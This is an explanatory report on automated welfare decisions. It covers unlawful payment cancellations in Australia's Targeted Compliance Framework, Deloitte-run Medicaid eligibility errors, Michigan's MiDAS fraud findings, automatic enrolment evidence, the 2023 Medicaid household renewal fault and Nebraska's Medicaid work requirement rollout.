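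The law now required two decisions, whether the person had a reasonable excuse and whether to cancel the payment, but the software had not changed. In each case, an official made only the first decision and recorded the answer. If the answer was no, the system immediately cancelled the payment. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) concludes that these cancellations were unlawful because nobody considered whether to cancel. There were 985 of them between April 2022 and July 2024, and they affected 964 people.

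The Ombudsman traced the error to a series of assumptions. The department believed that the amendment merely described existing practice, so it planned no changes to the system. Its policy staff thought the lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. In April 2021, when the bill was still a draft, Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and said a meeting to discuss its questions was "critically important". The department replied that no process would change, and the Ombudsman found no record of further concerns.

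Testing also missed the error. The department checked whether its software followed its business rules, but the Ombudsman found no assurance that anyone had checked those rules against the law. Services Australia looked for decisions without a legal basis, but its reviewers assumed that the automation had one. Rerunning closed cases would not have revealed the fault either, because the earlier decisions contained the same mistake. To find it, someone had to compare the program with the amended section of the law.

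Outside lawyers finally noticed the problem in September 2023, while advising the department on something else. The department took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations in July. The Ombudsman accepted that the department might not have needed to stop immediately in September, but said it knew enough to act once it had the draft. In his view, the department had left job seekers to bear the risk that its decisions were unlawful. The pause was also incomplete, because another 45 people later received automatic cancellations under a related power.

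First Nations people made up 46 percent of those whose payments the system unlawfully cancelled, but only 16 percent of the people using the employment service over roughly the same period. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy. These figures come from a second report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), which also examined the earlier steps towards a penalty. Services Australia rejected 27 percent of 18,170 alleged failures by people in the Penalty Zone after speaking to the job seeker, often because the person had been ill or had turned up at the wrong time or place. These conversations prevented some penalties, but they depended on how well job seekers could explain personal problems to a stranger over the telephone.

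The second report also criticised the remedy. The department reviewed each case and at first offered compensation only where it judged that a lawful decision would not have cancelled the payment. By December 2025 it had recommended payments for 651 people, and 604 had received a total of A$872,964, or about A$1,445 each. Anyone who wanted more, for example to cover a loan or a late rent penalty, had to file a separate claim and find evidence from up to three years earlier. The Ombudsman called this unfair because the agencies had made the error. The first letter to those affected also omitted the date of the cancellation.

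The 964 people lost their payments under one section of the law. Another section ends payments when people do not get back in touch with employment services within four weeks, and problems with it may have affected far more people. The Ombudsman cites in a footnote a September 2025 Guardian headline that put the number of Australians with illegally cancelled payments above 300,000. Cedar News' *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (2026) reports that the government has invited more than 50,000 people to apply for compensation. That figure is a better guide to the scale of the government's concern, but an invitation does not establish that a particular cancellation was wrong.

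The government's main remedy is to have a human decision-maker consider each job seeker's circumstances, including the risk of homelessness or domestic violence, before reducing or cancelling a payment for a missed obligation. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations promised this in December 2025 in *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). The Point (2026), a news site run by the Australia Institute think tank, put the funding for these reviews and for system repairs at A$44 million.

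The power that the system misused against the 964 is still on hold. Duggan, who heads the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, said in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* in August 2026 that it should return in early 2027, once the new safeguards were ready. Two other powers, including the four-week rule, resumed on 26 October 2026. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, says that more than 80,000 payments ended under the returning rules in one year before the pause, and that the department has left important questions unanswered. The department still has only a draft of the Digital Protections Framework, the safeguards for automated decisions that Parliament ordered in the same 2022 law.

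### Disability rules in Deloitte-run Medicaid systems

Code can also depart from the law by omitting a rule or testing rules in the wrong order. Medicaid is especially prone to these errors because a person can qualify in many ways, each with its own income limit. A disabled adult with a job may be over the limit for one kind of coverage and well under the limit for another. The rules engine has to check every route before refusing anyone. It also needs a record of the person's disability, or it will apply the wrong limit.

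Deloitte, the contractor behind Rhode Island's troubled RIBridges, dominates this business. At least 25 states have hired it to build or run systems that control access to Medicaid and other benefits, according to *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan’s Disabled*, by Pradhan, Liss and Wells (2026) of KFF Health News. NPR's *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people* gives a longer account of their findings.

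Marie Noon, one of the people they interviewed, has a rare inflammatory arthritis and takes eight medicines a day. She applied for Medicaid in Michigan in August 2025 through a programme for disabled people who work. The state is supposed to count only half the earnings of some disabled applicants. Noon's lawyer believes the system failed to register her disability, although the state already held the information, and therefore counted too much of her income. The state refused her application in September. When she called for help, state workers did not know the programme she had applied for. She paid for her medicines herself until the state reversed the decision in January.

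Other disabled people in Michigan had the wrong kind of coverage. In 2024 a lobbyist for mental health providers told the state that the system was automatically moving people into Plan First, which pays for birth control and sexual health services but not for general medical care. In January 2025 the state had Deloitte change the software so that it must check every other kind of coverage before approving Plan First. Michigan says it made the change to address advocates' concerns and "not to correct system errors", but the change is what one would expect if the old order of checks had been the problem.

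In Texas, Lilly Livingston, a young woman with Down syndrome, was recovering from jaw surgery in 2023 when she was enrolled in a similarly limited women's health programme. The state admits the mistake but says her Medicaid coverage never lapsed, which her lawyer disputes. Stronger evidence of the scale of errors in Texas comes from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. KFF Health News quotes its finding that system errors had removed about 100,000 eligible people from Medicaid, including some women who should have had coverage after giving birth.

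The Tennessee case went furthest in court. *Medicaid for Millions in America Hinges on Deloitte-Run Systems Plagued by Errors*, an earlier investigation by the same newsroom, reports that DiJuana Davis and her children lost coverage in 2019, after the state launched a Deloitte-built system. She joined a class action which argued, among other things, that the system did not reliably check whether people qualified through several disability categories. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that Tennessee had violated federal law and the Constitution. Deloitte was not a defendant, so the ruling did not settle how much of the blame belonged to the company.

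Deloitte's spokesperson told reporters that the company had found "no system anomalies causing routine denials of Medicaid for people with disabilities". She added that people lose benefits for many reasons and that the states own the systems and set their specifications. Michigan also says it knows of no widespread fault affecting disabled applicants. Enrolment in the category that includes them fell by 10 percent in about four years, but the state attributes this to several causes, including renewals after the pandemic and moves to other kinds of coverage.

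These replies are hard to test from outside. Noon's lawyer hears of two or three similar refusals a month, which could mean the fault is rare, or that it is common but few people take it to a lawyer. Reviewers could settle the matter by taking a sample of refused applicants with a disability on record and working out by hand whether each had qualified by any route. Without such a sample, even the company may not know the answer. KFF Health News reports that a Deloitte witness in a Florida lawsuit described a defect that had kept data about recent births from loading. Deloitte had fixed it by then, but the witness said he did not know how many cases it had affected. Many states' automatic renewal software had a related flaw in 2023 that made it judge whole households instead of each member.

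### MiDAS and the unanswered questionnaire

Michigan's unemployment agency launched MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. The software compared what claimants and employers had told the agency, including on claims several years old. It sometimes repeated Robodebt's error on a smaller scale by spreading a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks of the quarter.

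When the figures disagreed, MiDAS sent the person a questionnaire, often through an online account. Many recipients had long since found work and stopped checking those accounts. The form barely explained what had raised suspicion. If the person didn't answer within 10 days, the system could issue a finding of fraud without any employee looking at the case.

Fraud means that someone deliberately misled the agency. A mismatch between two records does not show this, since the employer may have made the mistake, and an unanswered message shows even less. Yet MiDAS treated a claimant's silence as completing the case against them. A cautious agency might have telephoned the claimant or, at most, demanded repayment of a proven overpayment.

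A person found to have committed fraud had to repay the benefit and pay a penalty of four times that amount, with interest at 12 percent a year. On a $3,000 claim, the total was $15,000 before interest. The agency could collect the money from wages and tax refunds, so some people first heard of the accusation when the agency took part of their pay.

When the agency later checked 22,427 of the automated findings, it reversed 93 percent of them. A fuller review covered 40,195 findings that the software had made alone between October 2013 and August 2015, and found that 85 percent, or about 34,000, were false accusations. An employee had played some part in another 22,589 findings, but that did not make them reliable, as 44 percent were wrong. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap between their error rates does not measure how many errors the employees prevented.

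Michigan stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings in 2015 and refunded about $21 million. The people whose money it had taken also sued for damages, and the state fought them in court for years. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court allowed their claim to proceed, and a few months later the state agreed to settle for $20 million.

### Why complaints did not stop these systems sooner

Most of these agencies heard about the problems long before they acted. Robodebt was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it going until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA.

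One reason is that the agencies left it to the accused to prove them wrong. A casual worker facing a Robodebt notice might need five-year-old payslips from an employer that had since closed. British parents had to show that they were living in their own homes. Raising another debt cost the agency almost nothing, while each recipient could lose days looking for documents. Many people paid or gave up. On the agency's books, a false debt that someone paid looked the same as a real one, so the scheme could seem to be succeeding because people could not defend themselves.

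The notices made cancellations harder to challenge. When Services Australia cancelled a job seeker's payment, its standard letter said only that the person had no reasonable excuse for missing a requirement. It explained how to seek a review in small print at the end. The letter was labelled a notice of a decision under social security law, but the Ombudsman doubted many readers would realise this meant they could challenge the decision before a tribunal. In February 2025, seven months after the department had paused the cancellations, Services Australia was still warning at least one person that another missed requirement could end their payment.

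People who complained successfully usually fixed only their own case. Australian tribunals repeatedly rejected debts calculated by averaging income, but each decision concerned one person, and the department went on averaging everyone else's income. In Florida, legal aid lawyers have often restored a client's Medicaid by writing directly to the state agency's chief lawyer, a route that KFF Health News says most residents do not know about. A complaints office that sees a hundred such cases can find evidence of a software fault by grouping them by cause, but someone needs the authority to order a repair.

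In the American systems this authority is often split. State officials and Deloitte staff turn policy into code together, and a KFF Health News investigation republished by Medical Xpress (2024) reports that it can take a lawsuit to find out which of them made a mistake. In a complaint about Deloitte, the advocacy group Upturn (2024) alleges that the company routinely charges states extra for changes needed to protect coverage, and that this cost causes long delays in fixing known faults. If that is right, a state may find it cheaper in the short run to let caseworkers correct files one at a time. US senators questioned Deloitte and other contractors about such errors in October 2025, according to WUSF's *Senators press Deloitte, other contractors on errors in Medicaid eligibility systems* (2025).

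Officials also had legal warnings that they did not follow up. In November 2014, before Robodebt began, lawyers told the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, that the proposed averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. The Department of Human Services was designing the scheme, and LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales, reports that the Royal Commission found no evidence that Social Services passed the advice on to it at the time. Nine years later the employment department asked for advice about its cancellations but kept cancelling payments while it waited. In both cases the software carried on by default, and stopping it required a senior official to admit that past decisions might be unlawful and that the government might owe people money.

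Even the Robodebt settlement requires people to answer a letter. According to SBS, the scheme affected about 450,000 people, but only those who registered by May 2026 can receive a payment from the new fund. Some of the others were not eligible, and some may have decided that the payment was not worth the effort. Services Australia already knew how to reach the eligible group members because it had sent them the notices.

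## When can people be enrolled or renewed without applying?

An agency can use the records it holds to pay people who never applied, as well as to stop payments. If software overlooks someone who qualifies, that person can still apply, as they would have had to anyway. But if it wrongly ends a payment, the recipient loses money they were living on. This is the main reason to give software more freedom to approve payments than to refuse or end them.

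### How many people miss out

Non-take-up means that people who qualify for a benefit do not receive it. In France, a third of eligible households miss out on the minimum income in any one quarter. Frey and Hyee, in a review for the OECD, report that about 20 percent go without it for three quarters in a row. The average loss is €330 a month. About half of the single older people who qualify for France's minimum pension do not get it. In Belgium, between 37 and 51 percent of those eligible for working-age social assistance do not receive it.

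Nobody has a list of the people who qualify but never applied, so researchers estimate their number. Typically they apply the benefit rules to each household in a survey and compare the result with the number of households that receive the benefit. Surveys often lack good data on savings, so some households that look eligible are not. Two German studies of the same benefit estimated non-take-up at 56 percent and at 35 to 37 percent, which suggests that any single estimate is rough.

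A benefit's rules greatly affect how many eligible people receive it. In 2016–17, Britain's child benefit, which nearly every family could get, reached 93 percent of those eligible. The Working Tax Credit, which depended on income and hours of work, reached 65 percent.

Clearer letters lead more people to claim, but mostly among those already in contact with the government. Frey and Hyee describe an experiment by Bhargava and Manoli, who worked with the US tax authority to write to more than 35,000 Californians who had filed a tax return but not claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit. The standard reminder led 14 percent to claim, and a simpler layout raised that to 23 percent. Most still did not receive the money, and a later trial among people who had never filed a return found no effect on claims.

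### Prompts, prefilled forms and full enrolment

With a prompt, the state tells people that they may qualify, but they still have to apply. Estonia writes to people six months before they reach pension age. A prefilled form saves applicants some of the work. Dubois and Peroni report that France has prefilled income data in housing benefit claims since 2021 and in minimum income claims since March 2025. Claimants check the figures and add any income the state has no record of, such as alimony or earnings from abroad. Automatic enrolment requires no application, so it can also reach people who would never have opened a letter about the benefit.

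Norway has paid child benefit without an application since 1998. The birth registration identifies the family, and software checks the case against the rules. The agency then sends a decision letter and pays the mother six to eight weeks after the birth. A person still has to approve the payment, but officials look into a case only when something is uncertain. Parents who want the father to receive the money have to apply.

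Estonia instead offers benefits to new parents, who must confirm before payments start. Since 2019, the tax authority has supplied parents' income and employment details when they register a birth. The parents then receive a message listing the benefits they can have, the amounts and the calculation. They can correct a mistake or decline before any money is paid, but a parent who ignores the message may get nothing. Norway pays such a parent anyway, so its decision letter has to make it easy to refuse the benefit afterwards.

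Child benefit suits both methods because the rule is simple and the register is nearly complete. The state already records births for other reasons, and children qualify for many years. Automatic enrolment does not require computers. Sweden made applications for child benefit unnecessary in 1948, largely by abolishing the means test, the check on a family's income. Families whose details are not in the register may still have to apply. In Norway, these include foster parents and the parents of children born abroad.

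### Why means-tested benefits are harder

Records can be out of date after incomes change or partners move in or out. The same word may also have different meanings in two benefits. *Automating Benefits* (Morgan, 2023) gives British examples. The rules for Pension Credit, a top-up for poorer pensioners, and for council discounts on local tax both exclude the value of a property where an elderly relative of the claimant lives. But they define "relative" differently, so an official cannot safely copy a claimant's capital figure from one system to the other. Income figures held for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, describe the last day of a monthly period, which may not be the date the council needs.

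Some income tests are easy to automate because the government already knows the relevant income. Estonia makes a yearly payment to pensioners who live alone and receive less than 1.2 times the average pension. The state keeps pension records, so pensioners don't have to declare theirs. Malta began automatically identifying working parents who qualified for an in-work benefit, and the number of recipients rose from 7,000 in 2021 to 23,000 in 2022. There was no comparison group, so other changes may account for part of the rise.

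A British trial had less success. Between November 2010 and March 2011, the Department for Work and Pensions paid about 2,000 pensioners an estimated amount of Pension Credit for 12 weeks without a claim. They had to apply to keep receiving it after that. Officials visited a second group of similar size to explain the benefit and help with the form. Other eligible pensioners received neither the payments nor a visit.

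By the end of August 2011, 8.6 percent of the pensioners who had received the payments had made a successful claim, compared with 13.1 percent of those visited and 2.9 percent of those who received neither a payment nor a visit. Each successful award cost about £3,800 in the payment group and £600 in the visited group. Some pensioners did not realise that anyone had assessed their case, and thought everyone in the study had received the same sum. Others felt they did not need the money, or feared having to pay it back.

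Morgan, whose firm makes benefit calculators, concludes that automatic awards are not currently feasible and that data should instead guide personal visits. The trial supports making those visits, but it is weak evidence against automatic enrolment because the pensioners still had to apply in the end. The department had required applications because it could not calculate Pension Credit accurately from its own records. That limitation is a better argument for Morgan's view than the low number of claims.

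### What one extra step did in Massachusetts

The best evidence on automatic enrolment comes from Massachusetts. Before the national health reform, the state offered free insurance to adults below the poverty line who had no other cover. Applicants filled in a six-page form and, once approved, chose among several free plans. Many never replied to the letter asking them to choose, so the state picked a plan for them. In 2010 it stopped doing so, and people who did not reply stayed uninsured.

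Shepard and Wagner (2025), in *Do Ordeals Work for Selection Markets?*, compared new enrolment before and after the change. Their control group was people with slightly higher incomes, whom the state had never enrolled automatically. Enrolment in the two groups had followed similar trends until the change, when it immediately fell by 33 percent among the poorest applicants and did not change in the control group. When the state briefly restored automatic enrolment in late 2010, new enrolment returned to its old level. It dropped again when the policy ended a few months later, so an unrelated cause would have had to start and stop on the same dates.

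This is a very large effect for one unanswered letter. Shepard and Wagner estimate that a premium increase of $470 a year would have reduced enrolment by about as much. In other studies of health insurance, reminders and offers of help have typically changed enrolment by 1 to 4 percentage points.

In Massachusetts the extra step kept out people who were good value to insure, although some economists defend paperwork because they think people who really need a benefit will put up with it. The people who had not replied were indeed younger and healthier, and Shepard and Wagner estimate that covering them was worth 34 percent less to society, but their medical spending was also 44 percent lower. As a rough illustration, if covering someone who replied costs $100 and is worth $100, covering someone who did not costs $56 and is worth $66.

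Shepard and Wagner express this with a ratio:

β = *ρ* × *σ*<sub>C</sub> / *σ*<sub>V</sub>

Here *ρ* is the correlation between what a person's cover costs and what it is worth, and the two *σ*s measure how much cost and worth vary from person to person. β is how many dollars cost tends to fall when worth falls by one dollar. If the correlation is 0.8, cost varies by $300 and worth varies by $200, then β is 1.2, so someone whose cover is worth $100 less also costs about $120 less to cover. When β is above 1, paperwork that discourages the people with least to gain tends to exclude the wrong people, unless it also screens out costly people for some other reason. In Massachusetts, estimates of β were often above 1.

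The study also found that $1 million of extra public spending would cover 55 to 66 percent more people through automatic enrolment than through higher subsidies, which go partly to people who would have enrolled anyway. These findings concern only applicants the state had already found eligible, so they do not show how well enrolling people from tax records alone would work.

Massachusetts also used defaults to keep people insured. When low-income members stopped paying their premiums, the state moved them to a free plan instead of ending their cover. McIntyre, Shepard and Wagner found in *Can Automatic Retention Improve Health Insurance Market Outcomes?* that this policy switched 14 percent of consumers a year.

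### Automatic renewal in Medicaid

Medicaid applies the same idea at renewal, when states must check existing records before they send anyone a form. States have several ways to renew more people from records alone. Brooks and colleagues report that 15 states accept income that food aid staff have already verified, and half of states will renew someone who reports no income if the databases show none either.

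Renewing people from existing records can spare most of them the form. The Kentucky Health Benefit Exchange reported that the state renewed 43,172 of the 51,576 people due in one month, or 84 percent, this way. National figures are less reliable. CMS (2025) warns that some states may undercount automatic renewals, because they record a case as renewed by form if they found the confirming data only after sending the form.

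### The 2023 household fault

During the pandemic, Congress gave states extra money on the condition that they not remove people from Medicaid. Enrolment rose from about 64 million to 86 million. The protection ended in March 2023, and states began reviewing everyone's eligibility.

Federal rules require states to check each person's eligibility separately. Suppose Dana's hours have recovered by the time her case comes up, and the wage record correctly shows $2,900 a month. At that income only her son qualifies, so the state should renew his enrolment at once and send a form only to Dana.

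Many systems tested the household instead. If one member appeared ineligible, they held back everyone's renewal and posted the family a single form. If Dana did not reply, perhaps because she knew she now earned too much, her son lost his cover as well. The state recorded this as a procedural denial, although it already had the information proving he qualified.

CMS noticed the pattern while monitoring the reviews. On 30 August 2023 it ordered every state to check its system (CMS, 2023) and gave them 14 days to do so (Georgetown University Center for Children and Families, *Breaking News*, 2023). States with the fault had to stop procedural denials for the people affected, restore their cover, repair the software and protect others until it was fixed.

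Three weeks later, CMS's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023) put the number of people affected at nearly 500,000 in 30 states, counting the District of Columbia as a state. GAO (2024), Congress's auditor, later counted about 420,000 people in 29 states. One of the 29 fixed the problem before anyone lost coverage. Fifteen states each had fewer than 5,000 people to reinstate, and two each had more than 50,000.

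A state could be missing from the list even if its renewals were not working. Georgetown University Center for Children and Families' *CMS Takes Swift Action to Require States to Address Medicaid Auto Renewal* (2023) points out that Texas was not in the total because it was renewing hardly anyone automatically. Texas had already ended cover for at least half a million children.

Some states had misunderstood the rule. Officials in Illinois told GAO that they had not read the federal guidance as requiring a separate check of each person, so the state had programmed its system to check households. West Virginia's Medicaid commissioner, Cindy Beane, told the Associated Press that "it was never clear that this was against the rule". *Medicaid coverage restored to about a half-million people after computer errors* (Lieb, 2023) reports that directors in Nebraska and Massachusetts also wished CMS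 had highlighted the requirement sooner. The regulation does refer to the individual throughout, but CMS did not notice for years that states were not following it. The Georgetown researchers thought people had probably been losing their cover because of the fault for a decade.

Comparing automatic renewal rates for children and adults could have exposed the error much earlier. Children's income limits are higher, so a correct system should automatically renew a larger share of children than of adults. The Georgetown researchers advised that if the two rates were the same, the state was probably getting it wrong. A single test case with an ineligible mother and an eligible child would also have exposed the error.

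Restoring people's cover took a lot of manual work. In New York, about 70,000 people, including 41,000 children, had lost cover in three months. The state gave them another 12 months of cover, and its employees reviewed the members of each household by hand until contractors could change the software. GAO reports that states had reinstated everyone in the count by January 2024, but that some were still doing individual renewals by hand in April. Restored cover can pay for past treatment, but it can't help children who missed care because their parents put off a visit to the doctor.

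States have until 31 December 2026 to comply with all the federal renewal rules, according to CMS's *Evidence Demonstrating Compliance with Regulatory Requirements*. Six-monthly renewals for expansion adults begin in January 2027, along with a work condition that will need its own data matching. Manatt's *CMS Issues Guidance on Six-Month Renewals in Medicaid* notes that most children will stay on a 12-month cycle, so members of one household will have different renewal periods. In a typical expansion state, the system would have to check Dana twice a year and her son once. A program that still treats them as a single case will have more chances to make errors.

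### People outside the registers, and people who do not want to be in them

Frey, Hyee and Minondo Canto observe that linked records miss people who have little contact with the state, such as undocumented residents and people sleeping rough. Linked records also work less well for people in unusual circumstances. France's pilot of automatic sickness benefits left out artists and authors, whose insurance arrangements were different. Even in Medicaid, GAO found 26 states that were not attempting automatic renewal for certain groups, such as people with disabilities and those over 65. Some states kept those groups' files in older software that could not access the necessary data.

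People whom the registers miss lose nothing from automatic enrolment as long as they can still apply. They would lose out if the agency closed its offices because most people no longer needed to visit. The agency would do better to use the time it saves to look for the people it misses, since letters do little to help them.

A second worry is that the state will enrol people who already have cover or do not want it. Duplicate cover was rare in Massachusetts, at under 4 percent. It is harder to tell whether people wanted the insurance, because those who did not want it and those who forgot to reply look the same in the data. Shepard and Wagner estimate that a year's cover was worth roughly $550 to $1,300 to an average person who had not replied, so most of these people probably gained. That argument depends on the plan being free. If a plan has a premium, automatic enrolment would bill people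 for something they had not chosen, so the state should offer the plan and wait for an answer.

Privacy is a more serious objection, because automatic enrolment requires officials to look up people who have not contacted them. Dubois and Peroni note that some countries must by law keep their registers separate. Ireland works mostly with survey and administrative data that do not identify anyone. Such data can show which groups or districts are missing out, but officials cannot use them to pay a particular family.

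Asking everyone for permission first would respect their choice, but it would bring back the problem of unanswered letters, which led Massachusetts to lose a third of its new enrollees. A sensible compromise is to ask when people are already dealing with the government, for example while registering a birth. People should also be able to check the information the state used. Portugal assigns some housing benefits from tax records, and recipients can see the data online and complain if it is wrong.

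### Who pays for a wrong grant?

Automated systems also enrol or renew people by mistake. A defect in California kept about 175,000 people on Medicaid after their coverage should have ended. With cash benefits, the agency may later ask for the money back, leaving the recipient in debt. Some of the British pensioners had feared this. Frey and Hyee report that few Americans took the option of receiving their tax credit early, because they worried about being overpaid.

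Suppose an agency automatically pays someone £100 a month on the strength of an outdated record, and finds the mistake after two years. The rules on repayment decide who bears the £2,400:

| Repayment rule | Recipient repays | Government absorbs |
|---|---|---|
| Reclaim everything, whoever was at fault | £2,400 | Only the cost of collection and any unpaid debt |
| Reclaim the last six months only | £600 | £1,800 |
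| Reclaim only if the recipient hid a change they had to report | Nothing if they were honest, £2,400 if not | £2,400 if they were honest |
| Never reclaim | Nothing | £2,400, even if the recipient noticed the mistake |

Reclaiming every overpayment in effect gives people a loan they never requested. They made no claim and no false statement, and they have probably spent the money. It also gives the agency little reason to check its records before paying. Never reclaiming rewards people who notice an error and keep quiet. Reclaiming only from people who concealed an error fits automatic grants best, because the agency chose the record and could have checked it. This works only if the original letter explained what to report and the agency has to prove concealment rather than infer it from silence, as Michigan's MiDAS did.

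The government can often afford to absorb the cost of honest mistakes. Suppose a register lists 1,000 people as eligible for a benefit worth £2,400 over two years, and 950 of them are. If people had to apply and 34 percent of those eligible didn't, as with the French minimum income, 323 eligible people would go without. Automatic enrolment reaches them all but also pays 50 people by mistake. Those mistakes cost £120,000 over the two years, or about £370 for each of the 323 people who would otherwise have missed out. If the agency reclaims all the money, 50 people who did nothing wrong must each repay £2,400.

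More frequent checks would limit the loss. If the agency compared records every three months and the error was visible in them, the overpayment would be about £300 instead of £2,400. But every check could also stop a correct payment. Brooks and colleagues found that 14 states check other income data between Medicaid renewals, usually quarterly, and that only five give people at least 30 days to respond when the data suggest they no longer qualify.

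## What happens when records cannot verify a new condition?

Automatic renewal works when someone has already recorded the fact that decides the case, such as a wage. In 2025 Congress added a condition to Medicaid that often depends on facts nobody records. Adults who qualify through the 2010 expansion must show that they work, study or volunteer, or have an accepted reason not to. Roughly 20 million people were in that group in the 2025 fiscal year, according to CMS's *Medicaid Program; Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026), the federal rule that implements the condition. The law gave states until 1 January 2027 to start, and Nebraska started eight months early.

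### Eighty hours a month

The rule requires adults aged 19 to 64 covered by Medicaid expansion to do at least 80 hours a month of work, education or community service. They can combine these activities, according to *Medicaid Advisory Committee (MAC)* (2026), a slide deck from Nebraska's health department (DHHS). Half-time study is enough by itself, as is earning $580 in the month, which equals 80 hours at the federal minimum wage of $7.25. Someone paid $15 an hour earns that in 39 hours.

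Exempt groups include parents of children aged 13 or younger, people who care for someone with a disability, pregnant women, members of Native American tribes, people in drug treatment and people who have recently left prison. They also include anyone who is "medically frail", a term that covers blindness, addiction, disabling mental illness and serious physical conditions.

In Nebraska, a new applicant must have met the 80-hour monthly condition in the month before applying. Someone already enrolled needs only one qualifying month since the last renewal, which currently means one month in twelve and will mean one in six when six-monthly renewals begin in 2027.

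The length of that window can determine whether someone qualifies. A landscaper who works from May to September and renews at the end of March would pass under a twelve-month window, because it includes the previous summer. A six-month window would run from October to March, so he would fail unless he qualified in some other way. If he were applying for the first time in March, only February would count.

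### From the wage record to the letter

The state first checks records it can already access. Wage data settle most cases of people with ordinary jobs, because the software only has to find one month with wages of at least $580, not the number of hours worked. KFF Health News' *Trump’s Medicaid Work Mandate Debuting in Nebraska to Much Dismay* reports that Nebraska also planned to use data held by credit agencies.

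To identify people who are medically frail, the state searches claims, the bills that hospitals and doctors send to Medicaid. Drew Gonshorowski, Nebraska's Medicaid director, explained in Tradeoffs' *Meet the Man Launching Trump’s Medicaid Work Requirements Months Early* (2026) that a diagnosis is not always enough, so the software also looks for signs of severity, such as a hospital stay or a wheelchair. He wanted to avoid exempting everyone with diabetes or a wrist splint. Allie Gardner of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research group, told Ballotpedia that enrollees have to pick through a 295-page list of medical codes to find out whether their condition counts.

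Someone who already meets the work rules for food aid may not have to prove anything again. Living in a county with a temporary exception can also be enough. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Tracking Nebraska Implementation of H.R. 1 Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements* lists these exceptions for Dawson County, where a plant closed, for five counties hit by wildfires and for eight hit by storms.

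Dana's wages would meet the condition. If she lost her job, her son's age would exempt her, provided the software linked his record to hers. In 2023 many systems wrongly used a mother's income to decide her child's coverage, and they now have to check the child's age when deciding whether the mother is covered.

If records don't show whether a person meets the condition or is exempt, the state writes to the person, who has 30 days to reply. Under the federal rule, the notice must explain how to show either, and how to reapply after losing coverage. If no reply arrives, the state issues a procedural denial.

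### Facts that leave no record

Suppose Dana's neighbour Ray, aged 52, gave up his job to look after his disabled mother. He is exempt, but no employer or tax office has a record of the care he gives. His mother's medical file may show that she needs care without naming who provides it. Volunteering is just as hard to check, since a food bank may keep only a sign-up sheet. People who earn money through apps or in cash often have no employer reporting their wages.

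Medicaid claims show an illness only if the person saw a doctor and Medicaid paid. They miss people who have avoided treatment, and they are little help with new applicants, who may have been uninsured for years. Mental illness can also keep someone from working without leading to a hospital stay. *Medicaid Expansion Work Requirements*, a page by the legal advocacy group Nebraska Appleseed, quotes Cheri Stollar, a Nebraska therapist who said she had already lost clients with severe diagnoses who could not meet the work requirement.

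Nebraska takes people's word for some of these facts. Volunteers and people who claim certain exemptions sign a declaration under penalty of perjury, usually without sending medical records or other proof. Workers and students whom the databases miss must send documents, such as proof of hours worked or a class schedule. Ray's form is therefore easier to complete than a self-employed cleaner's.

In a survey cited in Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *The New Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements Are Here* (2026), 29 of 43 states planned to accept declarations, nine were considering it and five did not want to. The federal rule lets people declare in 2027 that they are too ill to work, but from 2028 they will have to prove it, probably with a doctor's note. More than two dozen states have sued to block the requirement for proof, according to Tradeoffs.

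Declarations fill the gap in the data only for people who return them. Ray still has to receive the letter, realise it applies to him and send back the right form. Amy Behnke, who heads an association of Nebraska health centres, described people who completed the declaration online, then received the same form by post and could not tell whether they had to complete it again.

### Nebraska's first four months

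Nebraska began checking new applicants on 1 May 2026 and existing enrollees whose coverage was due for renewal from 31 July. About 70,000 people are subject to the rule. In March the health department estimated that it could decide 60 to 72 percent of cases from its records and would have to contact the remaining 20,000 to 28,000 people. By July Gonshorowski put the share at around 74 percent, though it varied from month to month.

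Nebraska had an advantage because it runs its own eligibility software and did not have to wait for a company such as Deloitte to make changes. It did not hire more caseworkers. Governor Jim Pillen said in December 2025 that the state would not add to its workforce for the new rule, and he imposed a hiring freeze the following July, according to NPR's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026). But the health department budgeted $8.2 million over two years for contractors' staff to carry out this and other Medicaid changes.

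By the end of August, Nebraska had dropped 533 enrollees and refused 557 applicants under the rule. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026) reports that 490 of the enrollees (92 percent) lost coverage because they had not supplied information. The other 43 did not meet the condition. At least 84 percent of the refusals were procedural.

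The health department calls the launch very successful, noting that 93 percent of existing enrollees kept their coverage and 86 percent of affected applicants met the requirement or were exempt. The 93 percent is a fair measure of what happened to everyone, but it includes people whom the records had already cleared. If the 533 who lost coverage are the other 7 percent, the state reviewed about 7,600 people. Records settled 74 percent of cases, so about 2,000 people had to send something in, and more than a quarter of them lost coverage. These figures are rough because they rest on rounded percentages and a monthly average, but they reflect the letter's effect better than the 93 percent does.

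Hardly anyone kept coverage by proving an activity that databases do not record. Of the 2,449 people whose coverage the state renewed because they were active enough, 97 percent qualified through income and about 70 people qualified through hours, study or volunteering. This may be because few people on Medicaid volunteer for 80 hours a month without also earning $580, or because many do but could not prove it.

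The results for applicants are less clear. Another 4,434 people failed to enrol for what the state called "any other reason". Some may have earned too much, and others may have given up over the new questions. The state's 86 percent seems to exclude this group, because if the 557 refusals are the remaining 14 percent, the state counted only about 4,000 applicants in all, fewer than the 4,434. Applicants were always likely to do worse than enrollees, because only one recent month of activity counts and the state may have no claims for them.

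### People the count leaves out

As with other procedural denials, the state's figures do not show how many of the 490 still qualified, how many later reapplied and regained coverage, or whether anyone found a job because of the rule.

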